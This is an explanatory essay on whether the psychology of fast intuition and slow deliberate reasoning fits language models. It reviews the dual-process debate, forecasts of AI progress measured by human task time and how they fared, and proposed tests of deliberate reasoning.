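# Fast Judgement and Deliberate Reasoning in AI: Forecasts, Tests and Evidence

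## Fast and slow thinking in people and in language models

Dual-process theory holds that people think in two ways. Quick, effortless thinking, such as recognising a friend's voice, is often called System 1 by psychologists, and slow, tiring thinking, such as checking a tax return, is called System 2. In the late 2010s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted both labels to describe what neural networks did well and what they did badly. Some forecasters have similarly reasoned that machines would first match people at whatever people do in about a second, and that harder thinking might or might not follow. The usefulness of the comparison depends on what the two labels mean, which psychologists have debated for decades.

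### A card puzzle and two labels

Peter Wason, a British psychologist, devised a puzzle with four cards that show A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards one must turn over to test the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 3 can break the rule. Around 10% of people choose correctly, according to *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013). Most pick A alone, or A and 3, the symbols that the rule mentions. Wason and his former student Jonathan Evans noticed that people who had picked the wrong cards defended their choice with logical-sounding reasons. In 1975 the two proposed that one mental process makes the choice and a different one justifies it.

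Other researchers proposed similar theories, and in 1999 Keith Stanovich gathered about a dozen of them into one table and gave the two kinds of thinking deliberately bland names, System 1 and System 2. With Richard West, he also found that people who score higher on intelligence tests more often give the textbook answer to such puzzles instead of the popular wrong one. Daniel Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) then made the labels widely known to the general public. Güss and Powell (2026) still count the theory among the most influential in cognitive psychology.

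Stanovich's table listed many properties for each kind of thinking, and readers took the lists for definitions, as though slow thinking had to be conscious, abstract, rule-bound and correct. Evans and Stanovich wrote their 2013 article partly to correct this misreading. They define each kind of thinking by a very short list of features and treat the other properties as correlates, which often accompany that kind of thinking but don't have to.

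| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs by itself once something triggers it; makes little or no demand on working memory | Needs working memory; simulates situations apart from present belief |
| Common correlates | Fast, parallel, unconscious, prone to bias | Slow, serial, conscious, usually correct |

System 2 has two defining features, working memory and cognitive decoupling. Working memory is the small store in which a person holds a few items and works on them. Cognitive decoupling is the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from the real one. For example, a chess player who wonders what would happen if the opponent took the bishop has to imagine the new board without mistaking it for the real one. People need this ability to plan and to test hypotheses in their heads. Evans had stressed working memory and Stanovich had stressed decoupling, but they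 regard the two as compatible because decoupling places demands on working memory.

The features in the lower row of the table don't always accompany the type of thinking they are listed under. A person can apply rules through working memory quickly and casually, so fast thinking may still be System 2. Intuition gives right answers where a person has learned reliable cues through practice, and careful reasoning can end in error. Evans and Stanovich dropped the word "system" in favour of "Type 1" and "Type 2" because the fast side covers many separate things, from emotional reactions to conditioned habits to skills practised for years. AI researchers mostly kept the older labels.

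Some of the better evidence that people have two kinds of thinking, rather than one kind they do with more or less care, comes from experiments that limit people's working memory. In one series of experiments without such limits, participants judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Told that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, 71% accepted that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is true but does not follow. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form when it concluded that some millionaires are not rich. When other researchers put participants under time pressure, or made them memorise something at the same time, they relied more on belief and less on logic. If the extra burden had only made the task harder, one would expect more guessing rather than errors that shifted in one direction.

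### The features that would not stay together

Critics have mostly attacked the long lists of properties. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul doubted in 2009 that the properties on each side go together as reliably as two-system theorists suppose. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that six either-or properties make 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and that only two should ever occur if the theory were right. Evans and Stanovich answer that nobody holds so strict a theory, and that hardly any theory in psychology would survive such a test. An imperfect correlation between the properties can still be useful.

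In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh of Yale went further, arguing that nobody had ever shown that four properties of mental processes (whether they are conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable) correlate. One of their examples, which the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* repeats, is the wrong answer that comes to mind on a well-known trick question about the price of a ball. The answer is uncontrollable, a System 1 property, because people cannot stop it from coming to mind, but it is also intentional, a System 2 property, because it comes only to people who mean to solve the problem.

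Gordon Pennycook and four colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, replied that the theory never needed the properties to occur together and could rest on a single either-or distinction. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, objected that if the one defining feature is not correlated with any other property, the theory predicts nothing. They also quoted recent papers in which the same defenders still described one kind of thinking as fast, autonomous and undemanding and the other as slow and laborious.

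The point about the defenders' habits is fair, but the charge that the theory predicts nothing seems to go too far, at least against the 2013 version, which predicts when the correlates should appear and disappear. Intelligence should help on the abstract card puzzle, where people must reason past a tempting answer, and should stop helping when a realistic story makes the right cards obvious. Experimenters found roughly this.

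Wim De Neys, a co-author of the 2018 reply, later raised a different difficulty. Suppose one tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and another holds 100, nine of them red. A person who draws a red marble wins a prize. Many people choose the big tray because it has more red marbles, though the small one offers better odds, 10% against 9%. On the traditional account, people who choose correctly must have suppressed their first idea and worked out the ratio. To test such accounts, experimenters ask people to answer twice. People give the first answer at once, under a deadline or while doing a memory task, and the second after as much thought as they like. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews these studies across several tasks and finds that people who end with the correct answer had usually given it the first time. In a large study of classic bias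 problems that he cites, constraints on deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%.

So at least some people can do intuitively some of what psychologists attributed to System 2. A defender of the traditional view can always object that the deadline was long enough to allow a little deliberation. De Neys grants that no experiment can rule this out, because the theory has no fixed time at which intuition ends and deliberation begins.

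If response time cannot separate the two kinds of thinking in people, whose brains at least resemble one another, it is even less useful for language models. A model's speed depends on the chips it runs on and how many other users share them. New hardware may cut a reply from two seconds to a fifth of a second without changing the computation. Correct answers are not proof of deliberate reasoning either, because well-trained intuition also produces them, so one has to examine how the model arrives at its answer.

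### How a language model answers

A large language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that developers train to predict how a text continues. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To answer a question, the model runs the question's tokens through a fixed stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the stack again for the next. Each run is called a forward pass, and a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 of them.

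A language model uses the same number of layers for each token, however hard the question is. A model with 80 layers computes its next token in 80 consecutive steps, whether the question is about the capital of France or the product of two nine-digit numbers. Each layer does a lot of work in parallel, so a single pass can draw on a large store of knowledge. But a single pass cannot carry out a calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the model has layers, unless some shortcut exists.

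A model can get past that limit by first writing out intermediate results, called a chain of thought, which later passes can build on. With L layers and T tokens of reasoning, the longest possible sequence of dependent steps grows from L to roughly L × T, so in an 80-layer model, 1,000 tokens raise the maximum from 80 steps to roughly 80,000. But a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a token, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. In 2022 researchers at Google showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make large models write out such steps, and that their scores on arithmetic word problems rose sharply.

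A reasoning model needs no such examples, because its developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. Many later models have a thinking effort setting that controls how much reasoning they write before answering. A fast answer is one that a model gives without writing any reasoning tokens first. The distinction is not always clear in practice, because a model that works towards a conclusion in its visible reply has also written a chain of thought, whatever its effort setting.

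### The analogy as its users stated it

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), did much to bring Kahneman's terms into AI. In December 2019 he gave a lecture called "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". He and Anirudh Goyal made the case at length in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), which starts with the example of a driver going home. The driver can chat with a passenger on the usual route, but has to ask for quiet and think when there is a roadblock. In their view, neural networks had become good at familiar tasks but remained poor at handling conditions that differ from those in training.

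They wrote that more data and computing power would be important but insufficient without further inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some kinds of solution over others. They proposed networks of specialised modules that communicate through a small shared workspace. The workspace would hold only about a sentence's worth of information at a time, which would force the system to reason in sequence.

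In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020), a group mostly from IBM, instead likened System 1 to machine learning as a whole and System 2 to the older tradition of logic, search and planning programs. They wanted to combine the two, but called the parallel "very loose", partly because human intuition includes some common sense and a basic grasp of cause and effect, which they did not find in the machine learning of the time. They also suggested that people may deliberate about one thing at a time only because their attention is limited, and that a machine might do better without this restriction.

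By 2023 the comparison had come to focus on chatbots. Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, wrote in a Stanford business school magazine that such models "move fast by default". A month later Karpathy (2023), a founding member of OpenAI, said flatly in *Intro to Large Language Models*, a one-hour talk for a general audience, that then-current language models had only System 1. He presented System 2 as a direction for future work.

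Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, used the comparison as a warning. He described language models as a giant external System 1, a source of quick guesses that someone or something else must check. He favoured having the model propose a plan and a separate program check whether it is valid, then accept it or return it with objections. Goyal and Bengio had made a similar point about people, who rely on System 1 to suggest candidates even when planning. External code of this general sort has since become common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the code around a model its harness and treats the model and harness together as the agent. Any judgement about "the machine" therefore depends on whether the term includes the harness.

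These statements were made before reasoning models existed, and they describe current models less well. Karpathy's was accurate for ten months, until o1. Bengio's is harder to judge. The models that learned to reason at length kept much the same layers as their predecessors and differed mainly in their training and the amount of text they produced before the answer. This is evidence against the idea that deliberate reasoning required a new architecture. But a chain of thought is a narrow channel that handles one thing at a time, which is much of what Goyal and Bengio had asked for.

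### Where the analogy breaks

Haggai Roitman, who works on search and language technology, reverses the comparison in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). He calls large language models such as GPT-4 "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce their answers one token at a time. He reserves System 1 for smaller models that sort an email or rank a document in one pass or a few, typically within 10 to 70 milliseconds, whereas a language model takes between half a second and five seconds. GPT-4 was a leading model when Karpathy said that language models had only System 1, and he and Roitman hardly disagree about how such a model works. Karpathy chose his label because the model doesn't reflect before answering, and Roitman chose his because it produces its output step by step, but these features are only correlates of System 1 and System 2.

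A more serious mismatch is in what a fast answer can contain. People acquire intuitions through practice. Someone learning a language starts by applying explicit rules with effort, and after years the rules become habit. People have time to learn only a few skills that deeply. A language model's training covers the writings of specialists in almost every field, and a single forward pass can draw on any of it. The same model may name the enzyme behind a rare drug interaction and then the clause of a treaty that governs salvage at sea, without writing out any reasoning. Few people, if any, know both by intuition, and most would have to look up either. If System 1 means what a person can do in a second, a model's fast answer can go well beyond it. It can also fall short, since a child counting the chairs in a picture may use more consecutive steps than one pass allows.

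The concept of effort also applies poorly to language models. In people, mental effort is limited and unpleasant, which is one reason they settle for their first idea. A model spends about the same computation on every token, easy or hard, and more thinking effort just means more tokens, which take more time and money. Working memory also applies poorly, because a person can hold only a few items in mind, while a model has thousands of tokens of text available at every pass, including the passes that produce a fast answer. If that text counted as working memory, every answer would use it, and using working memory would not distinguish slow thinking from fast.

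Decoupling is the feature that applies best to machines, because it is defined by what a thinker can do, without reference to brains or speed. A model may write "suppose the opposite were true", reason from that supposition for several steps and then drop it without letting it affect its other conclusions. Or it may write the same words and lose track of which statements it had only supposed. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by varying the problem and checking the answers, however long the model took.

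## The forecasts and what would count as System 2

Forecasters have mostly predicted how soon machines will manage tasks that take people a given amount of time, and have avoided asking how the machines reach their answers. This makes the forecasts easier to check. But if a task takes a person an hour, a machine that finishes it may not have done anything like an hour of thinking.

### The one-second rule

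Andrew Ng, the first leader of the Google Brain research team, was running AI at the Chinese internet company Baidu when he wrote the best-known forecast of this kind. *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016), a November article for business executives, offered the rule of thumb that AI can probably take over any mental task that an ordinary person finishes in under a second, either immediately or fairly soon. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour in security video and deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

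Ng had in mind systems that each learn one task from many examples of an input and the right response. A photo tagger needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts. So the rule covered many separate tasks, wherever someone had the data, but didn't imply that a single system could do them all. Ng also didn't expect slower thinking to follow soon. In January 2017 he told a trade fair audience that he found it inconceivable that computers could learn to think, given how little anyone knew about the brain, as Lashinsky (2017) reported in *Yes, AI Will Kill Jobs. Humans Will Dream Up Better Ones*.

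Ng gave no reason for choosing one second. Ilya Sutskever, then at Google and later a co-founder of OpenAI, had offered a reason in an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. He argued that neurons are slow, yet people recognise a face or a word in a fraction of a second. If a neuron takes about 10 milliseconds to respond, a tenth of a second leaves time for only about ten steps in a row, however many neurons work in parallel, so a network with 10 or 15 layers should be deep enough to do the same. Sutskever traced this argument to the early 1980s. He added that a network's power comes from its sequential steps, and that models that can take more of them should do better still.

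By 2024 Sutskever was using the argument to distinguish intuition from reasoning. In a talk transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, he said that deep learning had so far copied the intuition people use in a tenth of a second, and that systems that reason would be less predictable. A critic objects in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* that the argument treats an artificial neuron as equal to a biological one. The objection is valid, since a single living neuron may do the work of many artificial ones, but it mostly affects how large the network must be. The argument still explains why deep learning might master quick tasks first.

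### Ngo's scale of human time

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023), an AI researcher then at OpenAI, turned the idea into a continuous measure of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. People often talk about AGI as if it would arrive on a particular day. Under Ngo's measure, a system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. He gave examples for six values of t.

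| Time for the human expert | Some of Ngo's example tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia, recognise objects, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, use common sense, justify an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam, diagnose a patient, learn the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Write an insightful essay, negotiate a deal, review a scientific paper |
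| 1 month | Carry out a medium-term plan, write a large program, make a new discovery |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

Ngo judged in 2023 that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being 1-hour AGIs. Unlike Ng, he was describing one system across most tasks. He compared it with experts because most people have hardly any practice at most tasks. He set no limit on the machine's time or computing power. He expected that a system able to do a task could nearly always do it with a negligible share of the world's computers.

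He gave several reasons why longer tasks should be harder. Staying coherent over time is difficult even for people. The longer a language model works, the less its situation resembles anything in its training data. Training on long tasks also uses more computing power and takes longer, so developers have fewer examples to learn from.

A single value of t doesn't show how much a system's performance varies between tasks, because it describes only "most" of them. A system could match experts who have a day on some tasks and lose to experts who have a second on others.

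### From one second to one day

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, asked in the comments how long it would be before AI could act coherently for several days. Ngo replied with what he called a very haphazard estimate. Suppose that t was one second in 2023 and grows tenfold every 1.5 years. After y years,

t = 10^(y/1.5) seconds.

He rounded a day to 10,000 seconds, which is four tenfold steps from one second. At 1.5 years per step, that takes six years and leads to 2029. Ngo gave six to seven years for coherence over multiple days. But 10,000 seconds is under three hours. An eight-hour working day has 28,800 seconds and would take 6.7 years, and a full 24 hours has 86,400 and would take 7.4. The forecast depends much more on the growth rate than on this rounding. Ngo said that careful case studies could persuade him to double or halve the 1.5 years,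 which would put 10,000 seconds three to twelve years away.

Kokotajlo thought that the growth itself would speed up. He set out his own guesses, in seconds, next to his reading of Ngo's.

| Year | Ngo's view, as Kokotajlo read it | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | No limit |
| 2029 | 10,000 | – |

Kokotajlo's column grows threefold in the first year, almost sevenfold in the second and twentyfold in the third. He expected growth to accelerate because a system that is very good at all half-hour tasks should need only a bit more scaling and tuning to handle much longer ones. He also thought such a system could do much of the work of AI research, which would bring the next system sooner.

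The disagreement is partly about training. If a model can learn to work for a month only by practising on month-long tasks, progress will be slow and expensive. Kokotajlo expected that developers could train models mostly on short tasks, then add a little practice on long ones. He also conceded that the two views' predictions hardly differ until it is too late to do much about whichever is right.

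### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo also listed things that he thought neural networks would more likely than not do by the end of 2025. He expected most of them within about two years but added nine months in case other people graded more strictly. He named a few things that he expected the best people to still do better. There is reasonable evidence for six of the items.

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
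|---|---|
| Human-level awareness of being an AI and of its situation | Probably right |
| Better than most peer reviewers | Right for finding errors, less clear overall |
| Better than any human at any 10-minute office computer task | Wrong as worded |
| Prize-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books | Unclear |
| Best people still ahead at breakthroughs and new theorems | Right, for about nine months |
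| Best people still ahead at pursuing a plan over several days | Right |

The evidence on situational awareness comes from *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 18 models, none newer than 2025, with a group of 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school pupils. One set of questions tests, for example, whether a model can judge if its answer is likely to feed into an evaluation of its abilities. Situational awareness was the only one of the 13 skills compared on which the median model beat the people. The comparison is a bit odd, because a model has more reason than a schoolchild to be familiar with AI evaluations. Still, the skill is close to what Ngo had in mind.

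In autumn 2025, the AAAI conference, one of the largest in AI, ran a full-scale trial of AI peer review, giving each of 22,977 submitted papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside reviews by people. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, then collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On a scale from −2 to +2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human reviews for identifying technical errors, and higher on six of nine criteria. They also found more technical errors in the AI reviews themselves. Among committee members, 49% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

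Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which review came from a machine, so their ratings may reflect what they already thought of AI. Jacob Pfau set stricter terms in his prediction market on this item, *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*. He asked for an anonymised comparison and, separately, for a comparison of how well neural nets and researchers spot important errors. The AAAI trial provides fairly good evidence about spotting errors but almost none for the anonymised comparison.

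Ngo's prediction about office work failed because of the word "any". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. That was faster than most forecasters expected, but the best system still failed more than a quarter of the tasks.

In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025*, a blogger gave himself an A+ for predicting that AI could write a book with a mostly consistent plot from about a page of instructions. His evidence was a 2023 novella, supposedly at least 95% written by ChatGPT, which a *New Scientist* reviewer called "not awful". A passable novella is well short of prize-winning work, and it doesn't show that a publisher would accept a full-length book.

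Ngo's other predictions are hard to grade as worded. An app can be a simple shopping list or complex banking software, and "coherent" can mean many things in a five-minute film. Someone would have to try out AI's business plans to judge whether they are better than any individual human could write.

People were still ahead in mathematics at the end of 2025, when the best model solved about 41% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with automatically checkable answers. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that OpenAI had that month published a computer-checked AI proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that a mathematics institute selected in 2000. Machines were failing a quarter of simple computer tasks only nine months before one produced a proof on a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations.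 If difficulty for a machine rose steadily with the time people need, we would expect a much longer gap. Kokotajlo's acceleration could account for part of this, but the simpler reading is that the time people need is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a machine.

### Whether forecasters expected too much or too little

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, looked back over 18 months of forecasts. He reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to expect too much, and Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean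 six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. He also forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of his fellow panellists expected, but models reached 94% by September. He and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by this point.

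Todd gives two explanations for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he gave too much weight to the chance that it would return to the older, slower trend. He also misread what low benchmark scores imply. When ability grows by a steady factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big an improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that looks negligible can become respectable within a year or so.

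Others who graded forecasts reached less dramatic conclusions. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor collected notable public predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI, though Taylor notes that people who make bold claims about the next year tend to expect a lot from it. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. For example, respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the unusually fast scenario they helped write. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

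Differences in sampling and timing help explain why these findings seem to conflict. Taylor sampled people who wanted to be noticed, while Todd looked mainly at panels and surveys. Much of what surprised Todd also happened in 2026, after the period that the other graders covered.

Todd's figures also allow a rough check on the dispute between Ngo and Kokotajlo. The research group METR estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. Its estimate for 80% success passed three hours (10,800 seconds) in April 2026, while Ngo's arithmetic implied that AI would reach that length in 2029. However, METR's tasks are mostly about software, and both men meant nearly all intellectual work. The comparison therefore favours Kokotajlo on software but provides little evidence about other intellectual work.

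### The months behind a one-second answer

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, objected in the same comment thread that the time a human takes is the wrong measure. The string theorist Ed Witten could answer many questions about his field in one second, using intuitions he had built up over many years. These count as one-second tasks, even though most of the work went into building the intuitions. The AI systems of 2023 could not have answered the questions however long they ran.

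Byrnes gave an example from his own career. He once spent a month or two puzzling over a strange new type of lidar, a device that measures distance with laser light, and developed a set of concepts that fitted it. When someone then suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the consequences, even though nobody had asked him about it before. He argued that the ability that mattered was the one he had used in the preceding months to explore and form concepts for something with no close counterpart on the internet.

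Ngo answered that his framework already allows for this. Spending a month on new lidar research is a one-month task, so it calls for a 1-month AGI. But it is unfair to compare an AI with an expert on questions the expert has just spent a month on, because that preparation isn't counted in the time for the task. He thought GPT-4 would know plenty about lidar in general that the expert did not.

Byrnes replied that no one needed to pick the questions unfairly, since one could ask Witten to pose a question that no AI could answer and then answer it himself. Ngo said that an AI could also pose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes thought the time limit was cheating, since GPT-4 would not answer Witten's question even in a thousand years. But Ngo specifically wanted to compare a machine that has unlimited time with a person who has little.

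Ngo's answer deals with the length of a task by counting the preparation time, but it doesn't address the kind of thinking required, which was Byrnes's main concern. Byrnes compared two tasks that would each take a person a month. He expected language models to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book soon, but thought they would never be able to do new lidar research without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that models would not become capable of all one-month tasks at once, but expected the gaps to be shorter than someone without his framework would think. He also denied that the summary was so easy, because an expert who spent a month on it would form new concepts about the book.

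The mathematical results of 2026 are some evidence against Byrnes, since a Millennium problem can't be solved by retrieving a stock answer. They don't quite refute him, because a proof can combine known methods in a new way without building up a new field. A proof can also be checked, whereas a lidar designer often has to judge which idea is worth pursuing before any test is possible.

### Performance and process

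Scott Lowe made the most direct forecast about System 2 itself. His 2024 review of recent work, *System 2 Reasoning Capabilities Are Nigh*, argued that if the models of the time did not yet count as reasoning, they needed very little further progress to do so. His target was a neural network that performs System 2 reasoning "analogous to a human", so whether he was right depends on how closely the network's reasoning has to resemble a human's.

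One way to decide what counts as System 2 is by performance, meaning which problems a system solves and how reliably. Ng, Ngo and Kokotajlo all forecast in these terms, as do most of the people whose forecasts Todd scored. A performance criterion is easy to apply, and performance is what matters to an employer or a regulator. But a system can pass for the wrong reason, for example because the answer was in its training data.

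The alternative is to ask how the system reached its answer. Evans and Stanovich define System 2 by process in this way, and Karpathy and Roitman both had a process in mind when they gave language models opposite labels. Byrnes also focuses on a process, that of building new concepts. Sutskever emphasizes sequential steps, which is probably the easiest process criterion to apply to a machine.

A model's written chain of thought may not be what produced its answer, even though it reads like a record of the process. An experimenter can check by changing an intermediate result, say a 7 to an 8, and letting the model continue. If the final answer changes accordingly, the model was using that step. If it stays the same, the model either corrected the error or reached its answer without using that step, and further trials can show which.

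Both kinds of criterion are needed, because a machine could do everything that people use deliberate thought for while reasoning in an inhuman way, or could follow all the right steps and still fail on hard problems. The most useful tests measure performance but vary the problem so that a machine relying on a shortcut would fail.

### Five tests

**Long chains of dependent steps.** Suppose a task has n steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a model gets each step right with probability p. If the model never catches its own mistakes, it completes the chain with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. To run the test, an experimenter adds more steps of the same type. Accuracy well above pⁿ would count in favour of deliberate reasoning, because it suggests that the model finds and repairs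 errors. A sudden drop in accuracy just beyond the lengths common in training would count against it, if the model still had plenty of room to write. The experimenter should also ask for answers without any written steps, since a model that does equally well that way has probably found a shortcut.

Whether the model may run code affects what a correct answer shows. A model that writes a ten-line program and has a computer execute a million steps has solved the problem, which is enough for someone who cares about performance. It has shown that it can plan the calculation, but not that it can carry out the steps itself.

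**Rejecting a tempting wrong answer and allotting effort.** Asked whether a kilogram of feathers weighs less than a kilogram of steel, a model should say that they weigh the same. If the question compares one kilogram of feathers with two of steel, it should say that the feathers weigh less. A model that gets both right has used the quantities in the question, while one that has only learned to distrust obvious answers will fail on some ordinary problems. Famous puzzles in their original wording are nearly useless for this test because their solutions are widely available online.

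The second half of the test concerns how much a model reasons. It should write little when a question is easy and more when its first idea doesn't hold up. Its confidence should also match its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Li and colleagues included this measure in their tests of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Most of the models they tested fell well short of people on metacognition, although the best model narrowly beat people overall.

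**Working out unfamiliar rules.** The model has to infer rules that nobody had written down before its training, either from a few examples or by trying things out. The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known attempt at such a test. Success is stronger evidence that the model inferred the rules if it can also apply them to cases unlike the examples, and if it does as well after the experimenter replaces the symbols with others. A sharp drop in performance after the replacement suggests that the model had recognised a familiar puzzle.

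Byrnes proposed a much harder version, in which a person spends weeks taking apart a machine unlike anything on the internet and can then immediately suggest improvements. Unfamiliar video games are a test of intermediate difficulty. The blogger who graded his own 2022 predictions gave himself an F for expecting that by 2025 an AI could play a random game from the online shop Steam and usually earn at least one achievement.

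**Sustaining a long project.** Some projects take a long time only because they are large. Ngo pointed out that even the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took far more than a year, breaks down into parts that mostly don't require anyone to keep the whole proof in mind. A thousand copies of a model each doing an hour of separate work therefore show little about coherence over a thousand hours. A better test would be a project in which something learned late shows that an early decision was wrong, so the model has to notice the conflict and revise whatever depended on that decision. A system would fail if its parts didn't fit together, even if each was done well, or if it forgot what it was asked to do.

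**Doing all this across domains.** A model might pass the first four tests only in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result and developers can train on millions of checked attempts. Anyone who thinks of System 2 as a general ability would expect the same skills in law, strategy or criticism, where experts would have to compare the work without knowing who produced it. If a model improved only where results can be checked automatically, that would suggest a narrower ability.

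Peer review involves both sorts of work. In Biswas and colleagues' AAAI survey, the AI reviews had their largest advantage over human reviews in finding technical errors, which a reader can verify. They did worst relative to human reviews at keeping minor issues in proportion, which takes judgement about what matters in a paper.

Forecasting poses a similar problem. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks how far this skill extends to other kinds of question. Some are conditional, such as how a win for one party would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party can win, so nobody can observe how the market would have behaved if the other had won.

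## How many domains fast answers cover

Ngo's measure, unlike Ng's one-second rule, requires a single system to be good at most quick tasks. A language model can meet this requirement only if one kind of training gives it usable intuitions about medicine, contract law, grammar and street scenes. Research on how people acquire intuitions helps explain how this could happen and where to expect it to fail.

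### Intuition as recognition

Some professionals have much better hunches than others with just as much experience. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure. When they worked on this puzzle together, they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. By one estimate, a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how.

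Recognition of this kind needs an environment with valid cues, meaning regular connections between what a person can observe and what is true or about to happen. The person also needs enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those connections. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, so an experienced commander's unease is worth heeding. Share prices are different, because traders will already have acted on any public information that could predict them. The connections don't have to be perfect, since poker players develop real skill even though they often lose hands they were right to play.

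A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau fits this account. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance by experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease.

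### Practice on the written record

Training a language model meets the practice condition on a scale that no person could match. The network predicts the next token of a text, and the training software immediately compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the network. Some predictions require little more than spelling, but predicting how a medical case report ends is easier if the network recognises the disease, and predicting the next line of a court judgment is easier if it recognises the legal issue. One training procedure can therefore produce intuitions in any field that people write about often enough. Models that accept images also convert each picture into tokens and learn which text goes with it.

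This feedback concerns what people wrote, which was not always true. The record of a chess game includes who won. The typhoid doctor's notes, however, would contain a long run of apparently brilliant predictions, and a model trained on them would learn to give his hunches a lot of weight. In the fields where Shanteau found little expertise, a model mostly learns to predict what the experts would say.

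Even so, an imitation of a mediocre expert can be more accurate than the expert. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time and people don't. A language model may benefit in a similar way from imitating thousands of experts, but only if the experts respond to cues that help predict the right answer.

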